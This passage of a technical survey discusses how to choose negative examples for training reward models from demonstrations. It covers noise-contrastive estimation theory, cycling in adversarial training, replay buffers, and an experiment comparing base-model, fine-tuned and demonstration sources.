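where $I_F$ is the Fisher information, the average of $g g^\top$ over the data. The formula takes the data distribution and gives extra weight to points where the classifier's output is most sensitive to its parameters.

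Suppose the unknown parameter is the mean of a bell curve with variance 1. A point at the mean is uninformative, because a small shift of the curve hardly changes its height there. The formula therefore puts no noise samples at the mean and the most one unit away on either side.

When almost all samples are data, Chehab and colleagues conjecture that the best noise is concentrated on single points where $p(y)g(y)^2$ is highest. Their argument is not rigorous for such extreme distributions. When the unknown is the mean of the bell curve, these points are $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, above and below the mean, and putting all the noise on either one would be best. Numerical optimisation matched both results. When the unknown was the variance and the noise also had to be a bell curve, the best noise had 3.84 times the variance of the data.

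Equal numbers of noise and data samples are also not generally best. In the numerical examples, the best share of noise was usually below half when the noise differed from the data.

The gain from optimal noise is small, however. When estimating the mean of the bell curve, in the limit where almost all samples are noise, optimal noise removes 36% of the error beyond that of maximum likelihood. With ten noise samples per data point, that lowers the total error by only about 3%. Optimal noise is also hard to produce, because its formula contains the distribution being estimated. Chehab and colleagues conclude that in practice noise chosen to resemble the data distribution is probably close to optimal.

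Chehab and colleagues' result suggests that the ideal hard negative should be something the data source could plausibly produce, in addition to meeting the common criteria of being difficult to classify or producing a large gradient. For a reward model, that would be an answer that the expert might have written and whose score still depends heavily on the network's parameters. A bizarre answer would not qualify, even if it were difficult to classify.

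### An example with two bell curves

Suppose that one number $x$ describes each answer, such as how thorough it is. The negatives follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the demonstrations follow the same curve with mean $d$. The log-density ratio is then a straight line:

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = d\,x - \frac{d^2}{2}.$$

The reward model has to learn the slope $d$ and the intercept. The best classifier labels an answer a demonstration if it lies above $d/2$. It is right 50% of the time at $d=0$, 69% at $d=1$ and 98% at $d=4$.

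Fisher information measures how much each sample contributes to the estimate of the slope. With equal numbers of demonstrations and negatives, it is

$$J(d) = \frac{e^{-d^2/8}}{4}\;\mathbb{E}_{u \sim N(0,1)}\left[\frac{u^2}{\cosh(du/2)}\right],$$

and after $n$ samples the standard error of the slope is about $1/\sqrt{nJ}$. The table also gives the average probability that the best classifier assigns to the wrong label. In the logistic loss, a sample's pull on the network is proportional to this probability.

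| Distance $d$ | Best accuracy | Average probability of the wrong label | Information per sample, $J$ | Samples for a standard error of 0.1 | Samples for a standard error of 10% of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | 400 | impossible |
| 1 | 69% | 0.40 | 0.164 | 610 | 610 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.22 | 0.067 | 1,500 | 380 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.10 | 0.021 | 4,750 | 530 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.03 | 0.005 | 18,500 | 1,150 |

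The best distance differs between the last two columns. Reaching a fixed standard error of 0.1 takes the fewest samples when the negatives match the demonstrations, but the true slope is then zero, so the reward model can learn only that the two groups are alike. Reaching a standard error of 10% of the slope takes the fewest samples at a distance of about 2, where the best classifier is right 84% of the time.

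Which column matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. If the developer trains a policy with a KL penalty of weight 1 and the generator as the reference model, training multiplies the generator's bell curve by $e^{sx}$, where $s$ is the estimated slope. This moves the mean from 0 to $s$. An error of 0.1 in the slope therefore puts the trained policy 0.1 away from the demonstrator's average thoroughness, so the absolute error matters here, and close negatives are best.

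Best-of-N uses the reward only to rank answers, and in this example the ranking depends only on whether the slope is positive. A developer with 100 samples and negatives at a distance of 0.1 would get the wrong sign about 31% of the time, and best-of-N would then pick the least thorough answer. At a distance of 2, the risk is negligible. A generator that nearly matches the demonstrator is therefore a good source of negatives for the next small policy update but a poor one for a reward model used to rank answers.

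Another reason to avoid distant negatives is that they can teach the reward model less about other differences between answers. Suppose that answers also vary in correctness, independently of thoroughness, and that the demonstrations are only slightly more correct than the negatives. If the two groups are equally thorough, each sample carries 0.25 units of information about how much the reward should depend on correctness. If they are 4 units apart in thoroughness, each carries 0.017, about a fifteenth as much. The reward model can then label nearly every answer from its thoroughness, so little loss remains to train it on correctness. In language-model data, an obvious difference in fluency or formatting could similarly limit what the reward model learns from a smaller difference in accuracy.

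### When the negatives are too far away

Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) examined the same pair of bell curves in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, with the distance $R$ much larger than 1. If the model starts equal to the noise, the initial loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The lowest possible loss is between half and twice $e^{-R^2/8}$, which is about 0.000004 when $R = 10$.

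The loss is also almost flat near its minimum. At a distance of 10, parameters that are off by 0.1 have a loss less than a millionth above the minimum. The gradient there is so small that gradient descent with standard step sizes needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with $R^2$. Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss, needs exponentially many too. Liu and colleagues prove this for the exact loss with unlimited data, so collecting more pairs would not help.

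Changing the optimiser helps. Liu and colleagues divide each gradient by its length, so that every step is equally long however flat the loss is. For the bell curves, the number of steps needed then grows only as a power of the distance. Replacing the logistic loss with an exponential one extends this kind of guarantee to a wider family of distributions, although the exponential loss can be numerically unstable when data and noise are far apart. On images of handwritten digits, a neural network reached a low loss much sooner with the normalised gradient than with ordinary gradient descent.

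Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients in a related way, so slow optimisation may be less of a problem for reward models than the theorems suggest. But rescaling doesn't add information, and when only a few samples in a batch are hard to classify, it magnifies the random variation in those few.

*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, by Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), shows that having too few samples can cause failure on its own, even when optimisation is easy. They compared a broad bell curve with one a million times narrower, using a single-parameter classifier that could represent the true ratio exactly. They found the lowest loss by grid search, but with 10,000 samples the estimate was still far from the truth. Over the range of sample sizes they tried, exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly.

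Rhodes and colleagues call this gap the density chasm. In their experiments, problems began when the KL divergence from the data to the noise exceeded about 20 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). For the two bell curves of equal width, the divergence is $d^2/2$, so 20 nats corresponds to a distance of 6.3 and a best possible accuracy of 99.9%.

The divergence between demonstrator and generator can reach 20 nats over a long answer even if they differ only slightly on each token, because the per-token divergences add up. For a 300-token answer, 0.067 nats per token is enough, which means the generator gives the demonstrator's tokens a probability 6% to 7% lower, on geometric average, than the demonstrator does. The 20-nat limit comes from experiments on Gaussian distributions and images, so it may not hold exactly for text. Still, whole-answer ratios between a base model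 and an expert are probably often hard to estimate.

### Bridging the gap

Rhodes and colleagues solve the problem by dividing one easy classification task into several harder ones. They create intermediate distributions between the data $p$ and the noise $q$, train a classifier for each neighbouring pair, and multiply the resulting ratios. With one intermediate distribution $b$,

$$\log\frac{p}{q} = \log\frac{p}{b} + \log\frac{b}{q}.$$

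In the experiment with the narrow bell curve, 100 samples with bridges gave a better estimate than 100,000 without them. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) addresses the same problem with one classifier that handles several distributions at once instead of a chain of separate comparisons.

Rhodes and colleagues tried noise of different quality on images of handwritten digits, and measured how well each model predicted new images in bits per dimension (lower is better). A simple Gaussian noise model scored 2.01 by itself. Training one classifier against this noise gave between 1.96 and 2.01, so the classifier learned almost nothing, while adding bridges lowered the score to between 1.35 and 1.39. A far better noise model, a neural network already fitted to the images, scored 1.12 by itself and about 1.09 with either method. By this measure, starting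 with good noise helped more than adding bridges to poor noise, although the bridged model with simple noise generated more coherent-looking images.

Language-model developers often have a natural bridge, because the SFT model lies between the base model and the demonstrator. They can compute the ratio between the SFT and base models directly from the two models' probabilities, so they need a trained network only for the ratio between the demonstrator and the SFT model. In the earlier example of good, flat and broken answers, the reward model trained with SFT negatives learned a reward of 0.34 for a good answer. The SFT model gives good answers five times as often as the base model, so we add the logarithm of 5, which is 1.61, and get 1.95, the same reward learned with negatives from the base model.

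This suits policy training that starts from the base model. A policy that starts from the SFT model would overshoot the demonstrator, as in the earlier example.

### How far the theory applies to language models

The gradient's dependence on the wrong-label probability carries over exactly, because it comes from differentiating the logistic loss and holds for any network and any source of negatives. In the Bradley–Terry loss, the corresponding weight is the probability the model assigns to the negative winning. This weight is 50% when the two scores are equal and 0.7% when the demonstration already scores five points higher. Once a reward model separates weak negatives easily, it therefore learns very little from more pairs of the same kind.

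The argument for noise away from the data is weaker, because it partly depends on knowing the noise density. If the statistician in the bell-curve example knows both the noise density and the normalising constant and estimates only the mean of the data, the squared error multiplied by the number of samples is 4.0 with noise at the mean, 3.7 at a distance of 1.5 and 12.7 at a distance of 4. For a reward model that has to learn both the slope and the intercept, the values are 4.0, 9.2 and 185, so off-centre noise loses its small advantage and distant noise does far more damage. Chehab and colleagues likewise found that the best noise looks more like the data when the normalising constant is also unknown, at least when most samples are noise. The theory therefore gives little reason to avoid negatives that resemble the demonstrations when the goal is a precise reward from an ordinary reward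 model.

The error formula also assumes many samples relative to the number of parameters, so $1/\sqrt{nJ}$ would predict the error poorly for a reward model large enough to memorise its pairs. Extra negatives might also help less than $1+1/\nu$ implies, since drawing ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts adds no new prompts or demonstrations.

Correct specification is the hardest assumption to defend. The theorems of Chehab and colleagues require that some setting of the parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly. Every valid generator then eventually leads to the same $p$, and the choice affects only how quickly. If no setting does, part of the error remains however many samples the developer draws, and the noise determines where the model fits well. A network that responds to the size of a program repair more readily than to its correctness, as in the experiment by Damani and colleagues,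 behaves like a misspecified model. The developer of such a network should choose negatives for the features they train it to detect, even if this makes estimation somewhat less statistically efficient.

The distance between demonstrations and negatives also depends on the reward model. Wiliński and colleagues' eight-feature classifiers ranked a demonstration above a model output 83% and 91% of the time. If the classifiers' scores followed two bell curves of equal width, these rates would correspond to distances of about 1.3 and 1.9, close to the best distance for ranking. A large network that reads the full text of the answers could probably tell them apart more often, so the same negatives would be further from the demonstrations for that network and might already be too easy.

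## Theory and early practice: why training only on the newest negatives can go in circles

The efficiency results above assume a fixed generator. With refreshed negatives, the policy is the generator, so each new reward changes the policy, and each new policy changes the pairs that train the next reward. The policy can settle at the demonstrator's distribution, or later updates can keep undoing earlier progress.

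### Two players and one payoff

In game theory, the reward model and the policy can be treated as players in a zero-sum game. The payoff $V$ is the classification loss with its sign reversed and the negatives drawn from the current policy. The reward model chooses $D$ to raise $V$, and the policy chooses its distribution over answers $\pi$ to lower it, so one player's gain is the other's loss. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Ge, Xia and colleagues (2018) prove in *Fictitious GAN* that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, where the policy matches the demonstrator, $D$ is one half for every answer, and $V$ equals $-\log 4$, or about −1.39.

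Even an approximate equilibrium limits how much worse the policy can be than the expert. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) derives such limits for a large family of imitation methods, and *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) restates the result for games like this one. For single answers, suppose that every score the reward model can express has the same average on the policy's answers as on the demonstrations, to within $\epsilon$. If true quality is one of those scores, the policy's average quality is also within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's. The limit doesn't apply if the reward model can't express true quality.

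### The smallest cycle

Suppose the demonstrator gives brief answers half the time and detailed answers the other half. After each round of reward-model training, the policy switches entirely to the style that the reward model scores higher. If the policy starts with only brief answers, the best $D$ is 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.33 for brief answers and 0.5/(0.5 + 0) = 1 for detailed ones, so the policy switches to detailed answers. A reward model trained with only those detailed answers as negatives gives the opposite scores, and the policy switches back.

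The table compares this reward model with one trained on all the policy's outputs so far. When the two styles tie, the policy gives brief answers.

| Round | Policy's answers | $D$ from newest outputs (brief, detailed) | $D$ from whole history (brief, detailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | 0.33, 1.00 | 0.33, 1.00 |
| 2 | Detailed | 1.00, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 3 | Brief | 0.33, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.60 |
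| 4 | Detailed | 1.00, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 9 | Brief | 0.33, 1.00 | 0.47, 0.53 |
| 99 | Brief | 0.33, 1.00 | 0.497, 0.503 |

The reward trained on the newest outputs flips every round and never improves, although each version is the best possible for its own pairs. The reward trained on the whole history settles at one half for both styles. The policy still alternates, but its average over all rounds approaches half brief and half detailed.

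By coincidence, the newest-only policy has the same average here. But if 75% of the demonstrations are brief, it still alternates every round and averages 50% brief answers. A reward trained on the whole history favours brief answers whenever they make up less than 75% of past outputs, so their share of those outputs keeps returning to 75% and strays from it by less each time.

### Why the guarantees concern averages

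Game theorists call the general version of this remedy fictitious play. Each player assumes that its opponent will repeat one of its past moves at random, and plays the best response to that mixture. Ge and colleagues cite an older theorem that fictitious play reaches the value of any continuous zero-sum game from any starting point. They apply fictitious play to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones, by training each network against all earlier versions of the other.

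A store of past outputs supplies only one side of this, because the reward model trains against every earlier policy while the policy trains only against the current reward. This one-sided setup is enough in the example with two styles, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

No-regret learning gives a broader guarantee. A player's regret is how much higher its average payoff would have been if it had always played the best single strategy in hindsight. Let $\bar V$ be the average payoff over all rounds, and suppose both players have regret of at most $\epsilon$. Then no fixed reward model would have averaged more than $\bar V + \epsilon$ against the policies that appeared, or equivalently against a single policy that picks among them at random. Similarly, no fixed policy would have pushed the average below $\bar V - \epsilon$ against the reward models that appeared. The two average strategies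 are therefore within $2\epsilon$ of an equilibrium.

This argument adds up payoffs over all the rounds, so it doesn't limit what happens in the last one. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, study players who favour the actions with the highest total payoff so far, with a smoothing term that keeps them from committing fully to one action. In continuous time, each player's regret falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the time played. Yet in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, for any choice of smoothing term.

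Smaller steps don't make every game converge either. In an example from Ge and colleagues, one player picks $x$ to raise the product $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to lower it. If both follow the gradient with step size $\Delta$, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\Delta^2}$. With a step size of 0.01, they are 65% further away after 10,000 steps.

Reward learning is somewhat more stable than these games, in which each player's payoff is linear in its own strategy. The classification loss is curved in $D$, so each further step towards an extreme score adds more to the loss than the one before. In the game with two styles, if both players take small enough steps near the equilibrium, they spiral in towards it. The players in the table flip endlessly because they respond fully every round.

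To use the average policy, a developer would have to save every version and pick one at random for each answer. Developers normally keep only the last version, and the theorems guarantee little about it. The only result Ge and colleagues prove about the last reward model is that its output converges to one half everywhere, so it can no longer rank answers.

### Cycling and forgetting

Damani and colleagues, who trained a language model on human program repairs, list cycling and forgetting as two separate failures. In cycling, the players return to strategies they have abandoned. In forgetting, the reward model loses a distinction it once made. The reward model in the table would cycle even if it were a lookup table with perfect arithmetic, because the newest pairs contain no evidence against the abandoned style.

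The reward model can also forget without any cycling. A policy may stop giving broken answers early in training and never return to them. Later updates can then change the reward model's scores for broken answers, and this can go unnoticed because the training pairs no longer include any.

A developer can check for forgetting by scoring saved outputs from early rounds with the current reward model, and for cycling by comparing the policy's current outputs with those of earlier versions. A store of old negatives helps with both problems, so an improvement from adding the store doesn't show which problem it prevented.

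Uniform sampling from the whole history gives limited protection against forgetting, because the share of early outputs shrinks as the history grows. If the policy gave broken answers only in the first 10 of 1,000 rounds, at most 1% of the stored negatives are broken. Reserving a fixed share of each batch for early outputs would keep broken answers more common in training.

### Buffers in image generation and robot imitation

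Engineers began storing old negatives before the theory was developed. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) trained a refiner network to make computer-generated pictures of eyes look real, so that they could use the pictures to train another network to estimate where a person is looking. A discriminator learned to tell the refined pictures from photographs. They found that when the discriminator was trained only on the latest refined pictures, the refiner could bring back artifacts it had stopped producing earlier.

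Their solution was a buffer of refined pictures from earlier versions of the refiner. Half the refined pictures in each discriminator batch came from the current refiner and half from the buffer. After each round, half a batch of new pictures replaced randomly chosen ones in the buffer, so older pictures gradually dropped out. If the buffer held 100 batches' worth of pictures, a picture would stay for 200 rounds on average.

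When Shrivastava and colleagues removed the buffer, the gaze estimator's average error rose from 7.8 to 12.2 degrees. Training on the original, unrefined pictures gave an error of 11.2 degrees, so refinement without the buffer was worse than no refinement. This is strong evidence that old negatives can matter a lot, but it comes from one task, and we can't tell from the lower error whether the buffer prevented cycling or forgetting.

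Fu and colleagues brought the idea to robot imitation in 2017. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, they mixed behaviour from the previous 20 rounds of policy training into the negatives, because a reward fitted to the current policy can lose the signal it gave to earlier ones, which makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch on the final reward. They claimed only that mixing helps somewhat. They successfully reused a saved reward, but they reported no run without mixing, so it is unclear how much the old negatives contributed.

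Mixing also interferes with their correction for the generator. The classifier contains the policy's probability $\pi$, while the negatives now follow the average $\bar q$ of 20 policies. If $\pi$ is the current policy's probability, the best score becomes

$$f = \log p + \log \pi - \log \bar q,$$

which equals $\log p$ only where the current policy agrees with that average. The error is small if the policy changes slowly.

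Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, also stored old behaviour, but they did it to reduce the number of simulator steps needed for training. Generative adversarial imitation learning could need 25 million. Their replay buffer held the situations and actions from all of training, and both the discriminator and the policy learned from it. This cut the number of simulator steps by a factor of 10 on average.

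Kostrikov and colleagues regarded the old negatives as a compromise. A discriminator trained on the buffer compares the expert with a mixture of all past policies, whereas the original method uses only the current policy. Weighting each stored action by how likely the current policy is to take it would correct for this. They left the weights out because they are hard to estimate and can make training noisy, and the method worked well without them. Fictitious play offers a possible reason, since it also trains the discriminator on a mixture of past policies. However, they changed the policy-training algorithm at the same time and did not test removing only the discriminator's buffer. Their results therefore show that imitation can work well with old negatives, but not whether old negatives improve it.

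Robot researchers still use such buffers. *ADP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, draws its negatives from stored policy behaviour. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter robot policy on another policy's recorded joint positions, using the trained policy's last four batches of behaviour as negatives. When they introduced the buffer, along with new inputs, a new reward formula and stronger regularisation, the success rate was 26.2%, the same as before training. A later run with the same discriminator recipe and a policy learning rate 25 times higher reached 68.8%. So the buffer was not enough by itself, and it is unclear from these runs whether the later success depended on it.

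Task success is also an unreliable measure of how a buffer affects the reward. In one of Kostrikov and colleagues' tests, a simulated hopping robot reached about a third of the expert's performance with an untrained discriminator that gave every action the same score, because the reward formula turned that score into a bonus for every step the robot stayed upright. Zhu and Wang saw success during training peak at 42% with random noise as the reward, although they did not evaluate that policy separately. Scoring old behaviour with the final reward model would test the buffer's effect more directly.

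### How language models differ

Language-model training usually adds a KL penalty, and the example with two styles shows how much this can help. Let $L_t$ be the logarithm of the policy's odds of giving a brief answer in round $t$, and suppose the reference model, like the demonstrator, gives each style half the time. If the policy reaches its optimum against the logit reward from the newest negatives, the closed form gives

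$$L_{t+1} = -\frac{L_t}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 2$, the swings halve each round. A policy that starts with 90% brief answers goes to 25%, then 63%, then 43%, and eventually settles at 50%. With $\beta = 1$, it swings back and forth by the same amount forever. With $\beta = 0.1$, each swing is ten times the last, so a policy that starts with 51% brief answers goes to 40%, then 98%, then almost none.

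An SFT model often starts close to the demonstrator, which leaves less for the reward to correct. But as the last case shows, even a small initial difference grows if the model changes too much in response to each new reward.

Smaller policy updates help more. Suppose that in each round the policy covers only a fraction $\eta$ of the distance to its optimum, measured in log-odds. Then

$$L_{t+1} = \Big(1 - \eta\big(1 + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big)\Big)L_t,$$

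and the swings die out if $\eta$ is below $2\beta/(1+\beta)$. For $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is 18%, and a policy that covers 10% of the distance per round shrinks its error tenfold each time. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a pretrained policy outside language, which it claims stays stable under small, clipped updates. Its argument assumes that the discriminator is nearly optimal at every step, which a developer can't easily verify.

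Training may also end before a cycle develops. Shrivastava and colleagues trained one of their refiners for more than 600,000 steps, while Zhu and Wang trained their robot policy, which they built on a language model, over 300 rounds of new behaviour. A round takes far more computation than a step, but with only 300 rounds the reward has fewer chances to reverse.

These reasons to expect less cycling apply less strongly to forgetting. A language model can answer in many more than two ways, so a policy could move from one flaw to another for a long time without returning to the first. The reward model's pretraining probably helps it recognise garbled text, but many flaws are subtler. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point doesn't guarantee protection either. Shrivastava and colleagues penalised their refiner for changing a picture too much, but without the buffer it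 still produced severe artifacts.

Several groups have therefore adopted buffers for language models. Damani and colleagues draw half their negatives from the most recent outputs and half from a random sample of all outputs so far. Both sets contain only program repairs that passed automatic tests, since the tests already catch the failures. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* stores earlier positives as well as negatives, so that the reward model's training data change less between rounds. Others have applied fictitious play to self-play fine-tuning or used persistent negatives from earlier models.

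## Controlled comparisons of fixed sources: base model, fine-tuned model or demonstrations

A developer can generate the first negatives with the base model or the SFT model. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) compared the two, using demonstrations as the positives. They also trained a third reward model with SFT outputs as the positives and base model outputs as the negatives. This third model was the best at choosing answers, and on one task it was the only one that did better than random choice.

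### The experiment

The prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of conversations in which people marked the better of two replies. One part covers harmless replies to risky questions, and the other helpful replies to ordinary ones. Sun and van der Schaar ignored these preferences and had GPT-4 write the next reply in each conversation as a demonstration. OpenAI's content filter blocked many of the risky questions, so they obtained demonstrations for 25,600 of the 42,500 harmless training prompts, compared with 42,700 of the 43,800 helpful ones.

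The policy was GPT-2 on the harmless task and Gemma 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on the helpful task. After fine-tuning each policy on the demonstrations, they trained four reward models per task:

| Reward model | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Base against demonstrations | GPT-4's replies | Base model's replies |
| SFT against demonstrations | GPT-4's replies | SFT model's replies |
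| Base against SFT | SFT model's replies | Base model's replies |
| Human preference (for reference) | Replies people preferred | Replies people rejected |

Sun and van der Schaar then used each reward model for best-of-N selection among answers from the SFT model. Because the policy's weights never changed, any difference in the selected answers came from the reward model. They graded the selected answers with two reward models published by other groups, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness, and used GPT-4 to judge a smaller set of comparisons.

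### What the rewards selected

The table gives the published harmlessness model's average score for the selected answers. On the same measure, the SFT model scored 1.79 without selection and GPT-4's demonstrations scored 1.70. The last column shows how often the selected answer beat one generated without random sampling.

| Reward used for selection | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Wins, best of 50 |
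|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base against SFT | 1.90 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 81% |
| Human preference | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.06 | 74% |
| Base against demonstrations | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 19% |
| SFT against demonstrations | 1.66 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 17% |

At 50 candidates, the two rewards with demonstrations as positives differ by only 0.02, which means little because the reported variation is up to 0.12. Both are at least 0.73 below the other two rewards, and the base-against-SFT reward is 0.27 above the human-preference reward. On the helpful task, the base-against-SFT reward also had higher scores and win rates than the two rewards with demonstrations as positives, and it matched or beat the human-preference reward.

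However, the human-preference reward was at a disadvantage because it had been trained on much better answers than the GPT-2 answers it had to rank. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 52-billion-parameter model wrote most of the replies in the harmless part of HH-RLHF. The base-against-SFT reward had been trained on answers from GPT-2 itself.

Sun and van der Schaar used GPT-4 to compare answers chosen by the base-against-SFT reward with those chosen by the human-preference reward and with those from the SFT model alone. They showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted a win only if it chose the same answer both times. They also selected answers much more strictly than in the table, reaching a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the SFT model.

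| Comparison | Task | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base against SFT, compared with no selection | Harmless | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Base against SFT, compared with no selection | Helpful | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Base against SFT, compared with human preference | Harmless | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Base against SFT, compared with human preference | Helpful | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

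The 93.2% is less informative than it looks, because the human-preference reward won 94.3% of its own comparisons with the unselected SFT model. On the helpful task, picking from a large pool with any sensible reward apparently gave a big improvement. GPT-4 was also judging models trained on its own answers, so it may have favoured selections that resembled its writing. GPT-4 never judged the two rewards that used demonstrations as positives, so the evidence against them comes entirely from the published reward models.

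### Recognising the writer

Sun and van der Schaar had predicted that the base-against-SFT reward would do best because its positives, from the SFT model, and its negatives, from the base model, come from versions of one model. If GPT-4 wrote one side of each pair and GPT-2 the other, the easiest way to tell them apart may be a favourite verb or the layout of the reply, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers by GPT-2. They expected the problem to be worse with SFT negatives, since fine-tuning brings the policy closer to GPT-4 in quality and leaves the reward model little to learn from except the writer's habits.

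The two-bell-curve example from the theory of noise makes the argument more exact. Suppose answers vary in quality and in how much they sound like GPT-4, independently and with variance 1. The best reward then weights each feature by the gap between the average positive and the average negative. With a gap of $a$ in manner and $b$ in quality, the reward's correlation with quality, among answers from a single model, is

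$$\rho = \frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}.$$

The table applies this formula to two guesses about what fine-tuning changes.

| Effect of fine-tuning | Pairs | Gap in manner | Gap in quality | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Base against demonstrations | 3 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Improves quality only | SFT against demonstrations | 3 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Improves quality only | Base against SFT | 0 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
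| Changes manner more than quality | SFT against demonstrations | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Changes manner more than quality | Base against SFT | 2 | 1 | 0.45 |

If fine-tuning improves only quality, the ranking matches Sun and van der Schaar's prediction. They assume something close to this, because they treat the difference in manner between the policy and the demonstrator as something training cannot remove. But supervised fine-tuning also teaches the policy some of that manner, such as the demonstrator's favourite verbs. If a small model learns GPT-4's tone more easily than its judgment, the last two rows apply and SFT outputs become the worse choice of positives. The remedy therefore depends on what the policy learned in fine-tuning, which a developer would have to check for each model.

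### Worse than picking at random

Recognition of the writer can't fully explain the results on the harmless task. If the SFT-against-demonstrations reward had responded only to irrelevant habits, its choices would have been random with respect to harmlessness, and the average score would have stayed near 1.79 however many candidates it had. Instead, the average fell steadily as candidates were added. With 50 candidates it was down by 0.48, nearly as much as the base-against-SFT reward raised it (0.55). Choosing the answer that the SFT-against-demonstrations reward scored lowest would probably have worked quite well.

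One reason may be that many labels were in the wrong order, since the published harmlessness model scored the fine-tuned GPT-2 higher than GPT-4. This problem comes from the demonstrations or the grader, and would exist even if both models wrote in the same style. It probably doesn't explain why the base-against-demonstrations reward failed, since the base GPT-2 presumably scored lower than GPT-4.

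Another possibility is that GPT-4's style of answering is harmful when GPT-2 uses it. GPT-4 can discuss a risky question safely in detail. A similarly detailed answer from GPT-2 is more likely than a short refusal to contain something objectionable, but a reward model that has learned to recognise GPT-4's answers might score it above the refusal. The content filter could make this worse, because it removed demonstrations for about 40% of the training prompts, presumably including many where a refusal was the best reply.

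The length limit may also have helped the reward model tell GPT-4's demonstrations from the model's outputs. For evaluation, Sun and van der Schaar capped answers at the average length of the demonstrations, 48 tokens on the harmless task and 128 on the helpful one. If they generated the negatives under the same cap, any longer reply had to be GPT-4's, and any reply that broke off mid-sentence was probably the model's. Neither clue would distinguish base outputs from SFT outputs.

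These explanations call for different remedies, and the experiment doesn't show which is right. Having GPT-4 write deliberately bad replies would be a more direct test. If the reward model still scored them above good replies from GPT-2, it would be responding to which model wrote a reply rather than to how good the reply is.

### What SFT positives cost

Using SFT outputs as positives removes the demonstrations from reward training. The demonstrations then influence the reward only through what the SFT model learned from them, so a response cannot earn a higher score for anything GPT-4 does well that the SFT model did not learn. This loss could be substantial on the helpful task, since the fine-tuned Gemma still scored below GPT-4.

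The policy can nevertheless become better than its positives. The ideal base-against-SFT reward is the log ratio of the SFT model's density to the base model's, so it measures how much fine-tuning raised or lowered an answer's probability. Training the SFT model on this reward moves it further in the same direction. In the earlier example of good, flat and broken answers, the base model gives 10% good answers, the SFT model 50% and the demonstrator 70%. With the SFT model as the reference and a KL penalty of weight 1, the optimal policy gives 83%. Sun and van der Schaar call this extrapolation, and it is how best-of-50 selection could score 2.33 when the SFT model scored 1.79 and the demonstrations 1.70.

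Extrapolation also amplifies whatever fine-tuning made worse. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a small model GPT-4's confident tone but not its knowledge, and the share of its answers containing an invented fact rises from 2% to 4%. GPT-4 invents facts in 1% of its answers. The base-against-SFT reward gives an invented fact a bonus of $\log 2$, or 0.69, because fine-tuning made it twice as common. If answers differ in no other way, policy training raises the share of invented facts to 8% with a KL penalty of weight 1, and to 98% with a weight of 0.1. A reward that compared base outputs with the demonstrations would instead penalise an invented fact by 0.69, which would lower the share to 2% with a weight of 1.

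On the harmless task, Sun and van der Schaar also computed the base-against-SFT ratio directly from the two models' probabilities. Selecting from 50 candidates with this exact ratio scored 2.38, compared with 2.33 for the trained network, and the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The network had therefore learned the ratio about as well as the task required. It also needs less memory, because computing the exact ratio means keeping both language models loaded.

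### How far the result carries

GPT-2 and Gemma 2B were small even in 2024, and GPT-2 without fine-tuning continues text instead of answering as an assistant. Fine-tuning changed GPT-2 so much that almost any difference between its base and SFT outputs would have been an improvement. Developers now often start from a well-trained chat model, which fine-tuning on demonstrations may improve very little. When Wiliński and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, the fine-tuned model won only 50.1% of decided comparisons with the original. Pairs made from those two models would provide almost no information about overall quality, though the outputs would still differ in style.

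The demonstrations also all came from one model, GPT-4. Its style is probably more uniform than that of a group of human experts, which makes it easier to recognise. But human writing has its own marks, such as typing errors and plain formatting, and these might be just as easy for a reward model to detect. The experiment doesn't show which is easier to recognise, and it used no human graders. The published graders were small models, one built on GPT-2 and the other on Gemma 2B, so their scores may partly reflect their own quirks.

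A larger gap is that the three-way comparison used only best-of-N. Sun and van der Schaar claim in an appendix that the base-against-SFT reward does well with any method of optimising the policy, but the scores above all come from selecting among the SFT model's own answers. The comparison therefore didn't test how the reward model would score the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning can reach.

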